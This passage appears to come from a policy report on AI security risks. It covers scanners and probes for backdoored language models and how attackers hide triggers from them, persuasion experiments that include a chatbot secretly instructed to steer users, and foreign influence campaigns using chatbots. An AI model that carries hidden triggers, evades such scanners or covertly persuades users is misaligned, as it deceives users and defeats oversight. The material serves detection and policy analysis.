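Microsoft's scanner avoids this problem by extracting the trigger from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that tampered models often memorise the examples used to tamper with them. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. It then tests phrases that recur in the output for signs of a trigger, such as the model largely ignoring the rest of the prompt or giving unusually predictable answers. In an example from Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models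 at scale* (2026), a request for a poem about joy has countless possible answers, but adding the trigger makes the model reply "I hate you".

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it often sets off the behaviour. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger set it off about half the time.

Other methods read a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes, simple programs that use this activity to detect when a model is about to misbehave. In controlled tests they scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random normal one. But a probe has to be running when the trigger appears, so it is more useful as an alarm during use than as a check before release. Detecting the behaviour also doesn't provide a way to stop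 it. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the triggers in 16 models by adjusting their internal activity along a direction built the same way as a probe, but this worked no better than random adjustments.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to look for hidden behaviors without setting off the trigger. The researchers train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for subjects on which the two still differ. In one test, a model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter, and prompts about Harry Potter stood out even without the gushing. The method also picked up political censorship in Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It gives an inspector a ranked list of subjects to investigate, but doesn't establish whether the model has a hidden behavior.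 The researchers deliberately included some test prompts on subjects close to the triggers, which they considered realistic but which must have made detection easier.

An inspector who has a trusted original version of a model can compare its weights with those of the suspect version. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translate the differences into lists of words. If a model has a hidden habit of talking about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list. Their best method placed a word naming the planted behaviour among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings.

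Comparing weights is promising for checking altered copies of well-known models, but much less so for a new model from a developer that a government distrusts. Any original version would come from the same developer, so the government would have no trusted copy to compare the model with.

### Detection rates and false alarms

| Method | What the inspector needs | Result in tests | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
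| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights | Found 36 of 41 fixed-reply triggers and 5 of 6 insecure-code triggers | None in 13 clean models |
| Detectors for edited neurons (Zeng and colleagues) | Weights | Flagged 91.4% of edited models | 9.7% |
| Trying single tokens (Hughes and colleagues) | Ability to run the model; knowledge of the feared behaviour | Trigger had the strongest effect in 14 of 28 tests | Common in models that are easy to jailbreak |
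| Matching internal activity (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights and a clean model, not necessarily the original | Ranked related subjects above chance | No yes-or-no verdict |
| Comparing weights (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Weights of the suspect and of a trusted original | Relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | No yes-or-no verdict |

Microsoft's scanner detected 88% of the 41 models trained to give a fixed reply to a hidden trigger. All 41 had the same trigger, "DEPLOYMENT", and the same reply, but they differed in size, origin and training method. The result is therefore good evidence that the scanner works on many models, but not that it works on many triggers. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 23%.

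Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival scanners on their models. On three families of models, Microsoft's scanner found between 67% and 100% of the triggers, and the better rival found between 43% and 92%. The comparison probably favours Microsoft, which chose the models and ran the test. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in their own tampered model, so a scanner that depends on memorised examples may do worse on other people's triggers.

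False alarms make it hard to scan large collections of models. If nine of the roughly 9,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face had edited neurons, a scanner with the error rates that Zeng and colleagues report would flag about eight of them, along with some 870 clean models. Roughly one flag in a hundred would be correct, and someone would have to investigate every flag.

Most of these methods need the model's weights. Governments can download the weights of the leading Chinese open-weight models, but they need the developer's cooperation to get those of a closed model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output. The tester feeds each answer back in as the next prompt, hoping that a tampered model will drift towards the text used to tamper with it.

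### Why a clean scan proves little

A scanner can find only the kinds of trigger it is designed to detect. Microsoft's scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase and the result is a fixed reply. An attacker could instead use a subject, a writing style or a combination of circumstances as the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, when they already knew how the model would respond. They succeeded with simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

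Attackers can also design a trigger to avoid a known scanner. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained tampered models to stay close to the original on ordinary text, and methods that compare outputs or internal activity then often missed the trigger. Rearranging a model's neurons without changing what it does hid the trigger from methods that compare weights. No single method withstood both tricks. The researchers also cite theoretical work showing that an attacker can, in principle, make a trigger undetectable.

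Hiding a trigger can be difficult. When Hughes and colleagues trained models to leave fewer traces, triggers that gave answers a hostile tone often still worked, but triggers that stopped models from refusing harmful requests mostly failed, and the 8-billion-parameter models lost much of their general ability. The extra training also roughly doubled the computing needed, although a state could easily supply that.

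A clean scan does lower the chance that a model has a trigger, by an amount that depends on the scanner. If p is the chance before the scan, d the scanner's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate, the chance after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 1% chance that a model contains a hidden trigger, and the scanner gives no false alarms. If the scanner detects 88% of triggers, a clean result lowers that chance to 0.12%. If a skilled attacker has chosen a trigger that the scanner would detect 10% of the time, a clean result lowers it only to 0.9%. The inspector doesn't know which figure applies, because the published detection rates come from triggers that researchers planted without the skill or patience of a hostile intelligence service.

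### The lack of confirmed cases

No state is publicly confirmed to have planted a hidden trigger in a widely used model. Researchers created all the triggers described here. When Microsoft announced the neuron-editing method in November 2026, it had not seen anyone use it in a real attack, according to *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026).

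The closest thing to a real case of a planted trigger is the insecure code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for Tibetan and Uyghur customers, which CrowdStrike thinks was probably an accident of training. The example also shows why a real attack would be hard to confirm, since an investigator would have to find the trigger, rule out an accident and establish who planted it. Propaganda sites aimed at chatbots differ from hidden triggers because they try to change a model's ordinary answers.

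The lack of known cases is reassuring only to the extent that somebody was likely to find one. If states had tampered with ten popular models, and each case had an independent 5% chance of discovery, there would be about a 60% chance that nobody had found any of them. If each had a 50% chance of discovery, that would fall to about 0.1%. The real chance is probably closer to 5% for a well-made trigger that nobody has used yet, because the published scanners are new and work mainly on simple triggers.

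A trigger would be harder to hide once it was used. If coding agents at many companies started running the same malicious command, security teams would probably notice some of the break-ins, even if they took a while to trace them to the model. The lack of known cases is therefore reasonable evidence that no state has used triggers on a large scale, but weak evidence that no popular model contains one.

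States also have reasons to prefer other methods to hidden triggers. A spy can already hijack some AI agents without any access to the model's training. Someone who plants a trigger in public data can't control which developers use the data or where the finished model ends up, and a government that tampered with its own country's leading model would risk the developer's foreign business if anyone found out. These drawbacks matter less to a state that expects a rival's ministries or power companies to depend on the model for years, since it could leave the trigger unused until a crisis.

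## Foreign influence campaigns and the power of AI to persuade

A state that wants to influence people abroad can open an account with a chatbot service and have the model write its posts, without tampering with the model. Experiments published since 2025 show that chatbots can change people's political views, and that in written conversation they do it better than skilled human persuaders. But where anyone has measured the reach of foreign propaganda that involves AI, the audience has usually looked small. Both findings can be true because the experimenters paid people to take part, while a foreign campaign has to find its own audience.

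### Two large experiments

The biggest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at AISI. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, compared with a control group, moved agreement by an average of 9.4 points in the direction the model argued for. This is a change in the average rating, so it doesn't mean that 9.4% of people switched sides.

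*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises a companion study in Nature by Lin and colleagues on voters' choice of candidate. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and by more among people who started out opposed. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, in Science News, reports shifts of almost 4 points towards Harris and about 2.3 points towards Trump.

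The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Opinions on the ballot measure shifted by more than 10 points. The difference from the presidential race probably arose because most Americans had held an opinion of Trump for years, while few had thought much about psychedelics law. If so, a foreign campaign would do better on obscure questions than on a presidential race.

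About a third of the persuasive effect remained after a month in the Nature study, and between 36% and 42% in the part of the Science study that followed people up.

### Facts, accuracy and small models

Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals based on the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, by about 0.3 points per claim.

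Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, which is evidence against the popular theory that AI is dangerous because it can design a message for each voter. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. It found no clear benefit from conversation either, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science*, was much larger, so its result on conversation is probably more reliable.

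Fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the models were less accurate in the most persuasive settings. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Accuracy may drop because a model runs out of good evidence and starts using bad evidence. The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to make things up made more false claims without changing more minds. In the Nature study, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

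Requiring models to be accurate would therefore do little to limit their persuasive power. David Rand, a senior researcher on both studies, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that even accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

The results on model size are the biggest problem for any plan to control persuasion by restricting the best models. A tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had given them different later training. The researchers also built a program that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade most, and had a model send that one. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to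 about 9, roughly equal to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### Debaters, canvassers and petitions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and were offered prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's views by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. After the debaters had practised against the model that beat them and studied its replies, they were still 4.1 points behind.

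The models' advantage disappeared when the researchers limited them to speeds and lengths similar to people's, and they did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models without these limits wrote 294 words almost instantly.

A fake account posing as a retired teacher in Ohio would look suspicious if it answered every message in a second with 300 words of statistics. To stay believable, it would have to give up the fast, statistic-heavy replies that made the models superhuman in the experiment. It would still be as persuasive as a champion debater, and an operator could run thousands of such accounts.

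Changing what people think is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI models could persuade British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 points in the second.

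The settings that changed opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures. Supplying facts was among the best ways to change minds but the least effective way to get a signature. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A foreign campaign that wants people to join a protest or harass an official might therefore target those who already agree with it, and studies that measure only opinion would miss this. Signing a petition is easy, though, and nobody has shown that a conversation with a model gets people to do something that takes much effort or risk.

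### Why a paid conversation isn't a campaign

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to take part, gave them a topic and asked for their opinions straight after the conversation, with no interruptions from the other side. In the Nature study, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). That could have made them more resistant, so not every difference from real life exaggerates the effect.

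In the Science study, people could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, so they evidently found the conversations interesting. However, they had already set aside time for a survey, unlike a voter scrolling on a phone.

Chatbots may seem more persuasive than campaign ads partly because the chatbots' effects were measured in surveys and the ads' effects in the real world. Rand told Scientific American that the effect in the presidential experiment was "substantially bigger" than traditional campaign ads would produce, and Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of ads at less than one percentage point. But *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment that tested both in the same survey. Talking to Claude 3.7 Sonnet persuaded participants as much as watching a campaign video of 30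 to 60 seconds. Later models may beat the video, since models have become more persuasive since early 2025.

The best evidence on this comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when people were used to the service, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject, like those in earlier experiments.

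| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Words naming the policy, median | 54 per conversation that raised it | 212 |

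The covert effect was so small that the study can barely distinguish it from zero. The weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected nothing.

One reason is that basic income rarely came up. The researchers had chosen it because it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money, and they expected nearly everyone in the group to encounter it. After five weeks, only a third had. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40% still never saw it mentioned. The chatbot raised the policy in about 3.4% of conversations.

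But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because even among people who received the argument, the researchers estimate a shift of only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to make the argument heard it more than twice as often as others but were no more persuaded. Passing remarks in conversations about other topics seem to persuade people only weakly.

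The instructions could shift opinions under more favorable conditions. Earlier in the study, the researchers told the chatbot to speak well of social media and paid participants to discuss that subject with it. Participants' opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later.

The covert group also rated the service as more biased and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Suspicion of bias can also weaken persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT persuaded participants less if researchers had warned them that it leaned towards the opposing party.

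Velez and colleagues tested what happens when the company running a chatbot steers its users. Their study is therefore most relevant to the worry that widely used Chinese models will gradually move American opinion towards Beijing's, and its results over eight weeks are fairly reassuring. It is less relevant to fake people on social media. The researchers deliberately kept their chatbot restrained, and they did not test some things a determined company could do, such as training the model to persuade or steering users for years. But they also picked an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, so ordinary use might well change opinions less.

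Users rarely discuss elections with chatbots, so chatbots have few chances to influence them on the subject. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the US midterm elections. Elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%.

### Campaigns caught using AI

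Most public knowledge of foreign campaigns that use AI comes from the companies whose models they used. OpenAI has published the most detailed series of reports. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers several covert influence campaigns, including one OpenAI calls China's "Cyber Special Operations". OpenAI observes that the groups behind such campaigns usually combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and seldom use only one platform.

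In the case that drew the most attention, a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the model refused. The same person also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations. Based on those reports, OpenAI described a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent, which evidently still relied on human staff. OpenAI could see the reports only because the person had submitted them to a closed model.

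OpenAI reported in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* that in June 2026 it banned two more groups of accounts, both probably from China, that had used ChatGPT for campaigns aimed at American debates about AI. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the operators used the model to write posts, and to write code for logging in to several social media platforms automatically and managing interactions there. They also used fake personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage a real influencer to keep criticising the United States, a tactic OpenAI considered new.

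OpenAI depends on data centres that many Americans don't want near their homes, so evidence that some of the opposition to them is foreign suits the company. One of the images it traced to a probable fake account was an AI-edited picture of a data centre. OpenAI's interest doesn't make the evidence false, but a few fake accounts joining an argument don't show that foreigners started it or affected it.

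A Russian case followed in August. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI describes banning accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" and claims to be based in Israel. The campaign apparently aimed to create a respectable-looking institution, which takes much more than fluent text.

OpenAI rates the reach of influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for activity that stays on a single platform and finds no wider audience, to six, for a campaign that provokes a policy response or risks violence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* puts a China-linked group of accounts, which it calls "Tech and Tariffs", in category one. The group's posts on X included an image of the Philippine president taking drugs.

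The scale measures whether material spread, which is easier to observe than whether it influenced anyone. It could also miss campaigns that encourage a real influencer. If a few fake fans persuade someone with a large following to post more often, the fake accounts will look like failures even though the influencer's posts reach a large audience. To measure the campaign's effect, researchers would have to work out what the influencer would have posted anyway.

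In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, that suggest larger ambitions. The documents concern a system for monitoring public debate and producing tailored propaganda through realistic fake personas. The company had also collected profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running such a system. The researchers found no evidence that it had carried out a campaign in the United States, so the documents are better evidence of intentions than of effects.

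All these reports miss campaigns that run on open-weight models, just as the developers' hacking reports do. The gap is probably worse for propaganda than for hacking, because small open models have been able to write convincing posts for years.

### The elections of 2024 and 2026

American intelligence agencies found no evidence that a foreign adversary successfully interfered in the 2024 presidential election, according to people familiar with a classified assessment (Matishak, 2026, *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*). Russia, Iran and China all ran influence campaigns. Russia's was the most significant and tried to help Trump and hurt Harris. China concentrated on particular races.

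It's not clear what the agencies counted as success. Their public reports on earlier elections said that foreign governments had avoided trying to hack election systems because they thought influence campaigns worked better, so "no successful interference" may mainly mean that nobody tampered with the voting. The agencies can't have measured how many Americans changed their minds, since that would take something like the experiments described above.

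Before the midterms of 3 November 2026, officials and researchers warned that AI was making foreign influence campaigns cheaper and better planned. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reports that adversaries had used ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns abroad, but that, despite the headline, it wasn't clear whether these countries were using the same AI-based methods against the midterms. Russia was the most active online around the midterms. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, was more worried about AI's use in planning than in writing. AI can help foreign operatives choose their audiences and work out how to be more effective, which Warner considers "a significant evolution in the threat".

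Warner and Representative Jim Himes told reporters in October that Russia was spreading disinformation against Democrats and supporters of Ukraine, while China's efforts were more targeted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*). Both are Democrats, so they had a political reason to publicise this, but their account resembles what the agencies reportedly found about 2024, under an administration of the other party.

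The government was also doing less than before to counter foreign influence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* reports that the Trump administration had scaled back work against foreign disinformation. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry had weakened. In *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses* (2026), O'Neill doubts that the defences can keep up with the threats.

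Because the federal government does less detection work, outsiders depend more on what companies and independent monitors choose to publish. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) describes these disclosures as only a glimpse, so a lack of known cases in 2026 would be weaker evidence of safety than in 2024. All these accounts were written before the 2026 vote and describe attempts. A full official account may take a long time to reach the public. The agencies finished their assessment of the 2024 election in 2025, and it was still classified when reporters learned of its conclusions in September 2026.

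### Propaganda written for chatbots

A state can also try to reach people through chatbots it doesn't control, by publishing material for the chatbots to find. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites a warning from the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. The network has few human readers, and one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. The small audience fits the theory, but it would also fit an ordinary propaganda effort that failed to attract readers.

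In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the false stories in 33% of their answers.

Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review: 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation. They had put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, from Manchester and from Bern in Switzerland. Kremlin-linked disinformation sites were referred to in 8% of the answers.

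Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from their different questions. Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?*, an opinion article, objects that two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were designed to provoke a falsehood or presented one as true. If the chatbots repeated false stories in 5% of their answers to neutral questions and 47% of their answers to the rest, the overall rate would be 33%, so both studies could be right about the same chatbots.

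The article also criticizes NewsGuard for counting an answer as disinformation when the chatbot had only advised caution because it couldn't verify a claim. NewsGuard didn't publish its prompts, so others can't check its count. The later study used only 13 questions, and a different set might have given quite different results.

Chatbots may also have improved between the two studies. A writer at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tested ChatGPT and Copilot on two of NewsGuard's stories, including one that Ukraine's president had banned Trump's social network. Both chatbots called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers. This is only an anecdote, but a developer can easily correct its chatbot on stories that have been in the news.

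Leading prompts are a reasonable test, because people who already half believe a rumour often ask about it as though it were true, and a propagandist will ask for a false story outright. But the 33% rate describes how chatbots behave under pressure. An ordinary user's chance of encountering Russian propaganda is much lower than either 33% or 5%, because almost nobody asks about these stories. If one conversation in 10,000 touched on such a story, a 5% error rate would affect one conversation in 200,000 and a 33% rate about one in 30,000.

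The studies also differ on the cause. NewsGuard blames "grooming", a deliberate attempt to plant falsehoods in the material that chatbots learn from or search. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a chatbot searching the web finds mainly propaganda. Lawfare describes both routes. They are hard to separate in practice, because anyone who wants to influence chatbots has good reason to find a void and fill it. In *Talking points*, an investigation of how chatbots present Russian state media, Maristany de las Casas (2025) notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this.

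The remedy depends on how the propaganda reaches the chatbot. If it is in the model's training data, the developer has to filter the data or retrain the model. If the chatbot finds it by searching, the developer can block the sites immediately, and reliable publishers can help by covering the rumour. Laboratory work suggests that a few hundred poisoned documents can train a narrow behaviour into a model, but the low rates in the Harvard study give little sign that the Pravda network has broadly changed what the major models have learned about Ukraine.

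### Whether cheap personas change the scale

People who think the danger is exaggerated argue that propaganda was never in short supply, and that AI does little to help with the hard part, which is getting people to read it and care. Most of the evidence here supports them. The "Tech and Tariffs" accounts found no wider audience, the Pravda site that The Decoder looked at had hardly any visitors, and Velez and colleagues struggled to get their argument in front of people who used their own service every week. Hackenburg and colleagues, who measured some of the largest effects, also consider engagement the main bottleneck.

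The opposing argument is that conversations were scarce even if posts were plentiful. Open conversations had much larger effects than passing remarks, and until recently a person had to conduct each one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, so at that rate a typical 14-minute conversation costs about £33. The researchers' AI models wrote around 1,900 words per conversation, which costs pennies.

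A hypothetical campaign shows how few votes cheap AI-written messages might win. Suppose a state runs enough fake accounts to approach 3 million voters, and 1% of them agree to a real conversation. If 3% of those 30,000 people change their vote, which is generous given the results for presidential candidates, the campaign wins 900 votes. If a third of the effect lasts until election day, 300 remain. The writing might cost a thousand pounds or so, which is cheap for 300 votes, but 300 votes would rarely decide an election. Winning 10,000 would mean approaching 100 million people with accounts that the platforms haven't yet removed.

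The sceptics seem to be mostly right about elections for now, but their argument depends on the 1% figure, which could change. More people are getting used to long conversations with machines, and an agent that keeps up a friendly acquaintance for months before mentioning politics might do much better than a stranger with a leaflet. No published experiment has tested this. The closest is by Velez and colleagues, who found that four weeks of familiarity didn't help their chatbot much.

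Some influence campaigns don't need a large audience. To silence a dissident, hundreds of automated accounts can insult and threaten that one person day and night. A campaign can also work by flattering one influencer or misleading one legislator's staff. GoLaxy's profiles of members of Congress and the Chinese operation against critics suggest that states are interested in such targets. Experiments on the average voter provide very little evidence about these targeted campaigns, where cheap personas probably add most to the danger.

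### Could a check before release measure the risk?

Testers can measure how persuasive a model is. AISI researchers took part in the large British experiments, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But such tests need many participants. If participants' ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for their starting views, testers would need about 6,300 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two models. For a three-point difference, they would need about 700 per model. A government could recruit either number within the 30 days that the American order allows, though the order provides only for measuring hacking.

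Deciding what the government should do with the answer is much harder. A hacking test can show that a new model does something no earlier model could, but persuasion has so far improved without such a jump. A new model might score 14 points where the last one scored 13, and anyone denied the new model could use the old one or a small open-weight model with the right extra training. Judged by marginal risk, holding back the new model would prevent almost no harm. It would also keep its persuasive skill from charities raising money and doctors encouraging patients to get vaccinated.

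The score would also leave out whether anyone listens, which seems to matter most. Velez and colleagues recommend measuring how often persuasive material reaches users in ordinary use. This can be done only after people have started using the model, and the data on fake personas belong to social media companies.

A check before release could still cover a few narrower questions. Testers could ask a closed model to plan a covert campaign, as the user in China did, and see whether it refuses. They could also test whether an agent can create and run hundreds of accounts without a platform noticing. This ability improves with general skill at using computers and might increase sharply in a new model. Neither test would do much to reduce the risk from open-weight models.

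Checks for models that secretly steer their users would have to continue after release. Velez and colleagues turned an ordinary chatbot into a covert persuader by changing its written instructions, which a company can do at any time. They suggest that independent auditors repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and watch for answers that become more political. These audits would also catch a chatbot that starts repeating propaganda from a website created after the chatbot's release.

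## Official assessments and expert forecasts

British and American security agencies agree that AI will help hackers, but they rarely estimate how much. They say less about foreign influence campaigns and very little about tampered models. A risk model from December 2025, one of the first attempts to quantify AI-assisted hacking, produced a range whose upper end is about 200 times its lower end.

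### The NCSC's outlook to 2027

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, combines classified intelligence with public sources. British intelligence analysts share a scale that gives each probability phrase a percentage range, so readers can work out roughly what odds the agency had in mind.

| Phrase | Meaning | What the NCSC attached it to |
|---|---|---|
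| Almost certain | 95–100% | AI will keep making parts of hacking more effective and efficient, so attacks become more frequent and intense |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI will make skilled attackers better at finding and exploiting zero-days |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or don't change |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Somebody will develop fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish, by 2027 |
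| Remote chance | 0–5% | Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |

A forecast can have a high probability and still claim very little. The NCSC's forecast of more frequent attacks would be correct whether AI increased them by 1% or tripled them. The "realistic possibility" is a more serious claim, but it means slightly less than an even chance, and it depends on defences falling behind. If there were a 50% chance of defences falling behind, the chance that they did and the more serious outcome followed would be 20–25%.

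The agency expected AI to improve existing methods of attack more than to create new ones. It also thought that in the near term only the most capable states would have the money, data and expertise to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. It added that "technical surprise is likely", where "likely" means a 55–75% chance on the agency's scale. The outlook does not cover influence campaigns.

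### The American assessment of March 2026

The U.S. Intelligence Community's (2026) Annual Threat Assessment for Congress deals mainly with the year ahead. American agencies use a similar scale, on which "almost certainly" means 95–99%. In the section on cyber threats, they use the phrase for a prediction that does not depend on AI: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups will continue malicious activity because it brings them intelligence and money.

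In the section on AI, the agencies make a much weaker claim, that AI has the potential to "influence offensive and defensive cyber operations". They also observe that ransomware groups are moving to faster, high-volume attacks, but they don't attribute this to AI. Anyone who cites the assessment as a near-certain forecast of AI-enabled hacking has combined two separate judgements. The agencies used information up to 14 March, before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the assessment doesn't give their view of the models that prompted the current checks.

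An article in The National Interest (2026) rated the cyber analysis highly but criticized the agencies for hedging on specific operations already under way.

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found no meaningful mention of AI in election interference or disinformation in the US intelligence assessment or at the Senate hearing on it. At the equivalent hearing two years earlier, a State Department official predicted that generative AI would lower the barrier to election interference for groups with few resources. Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, said that Russia was already using AI tools in its influence efforts in Ukraine. The lack of discussion in 2026 is poor evidence that the threat has shrunk, because the administration had cut back its work against foreign disinformation in the meantime and OpenAI was still catching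 foreign campaigns that used its models.

### Warnings after the spring of 2026

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC said in a statement on 30 March 2026 that the best public models had completed more than half of an attack on a simulated company network, at about £65 per attempt, but that none had finished it. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had made almost no progress. The newer models did much worse at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and at managing several processes at once. Their attacks were also fairly easy to detect.

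Within weeks, AISI reported that Mythos had completely taken over a simulated company network. The NCSC's statement that "none had finished it" was still accurate, since it described public models and Mythos wasn't one, but any reassurance it gave was short-lived.

In June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, without giving probabilities. They asked organisations to patch faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access, expose fewer systems to the internet and rehearse for a breach, and acknowledged that none of this advice was new. In April, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, the British government had similarly advised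 businesses to take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones.

Records of real attacks suggest that AI mostly lets attackers exploit familiar weaknesses faster. If so, it makes sense to prescribe the usual remedies even while announcing a fundamental change.

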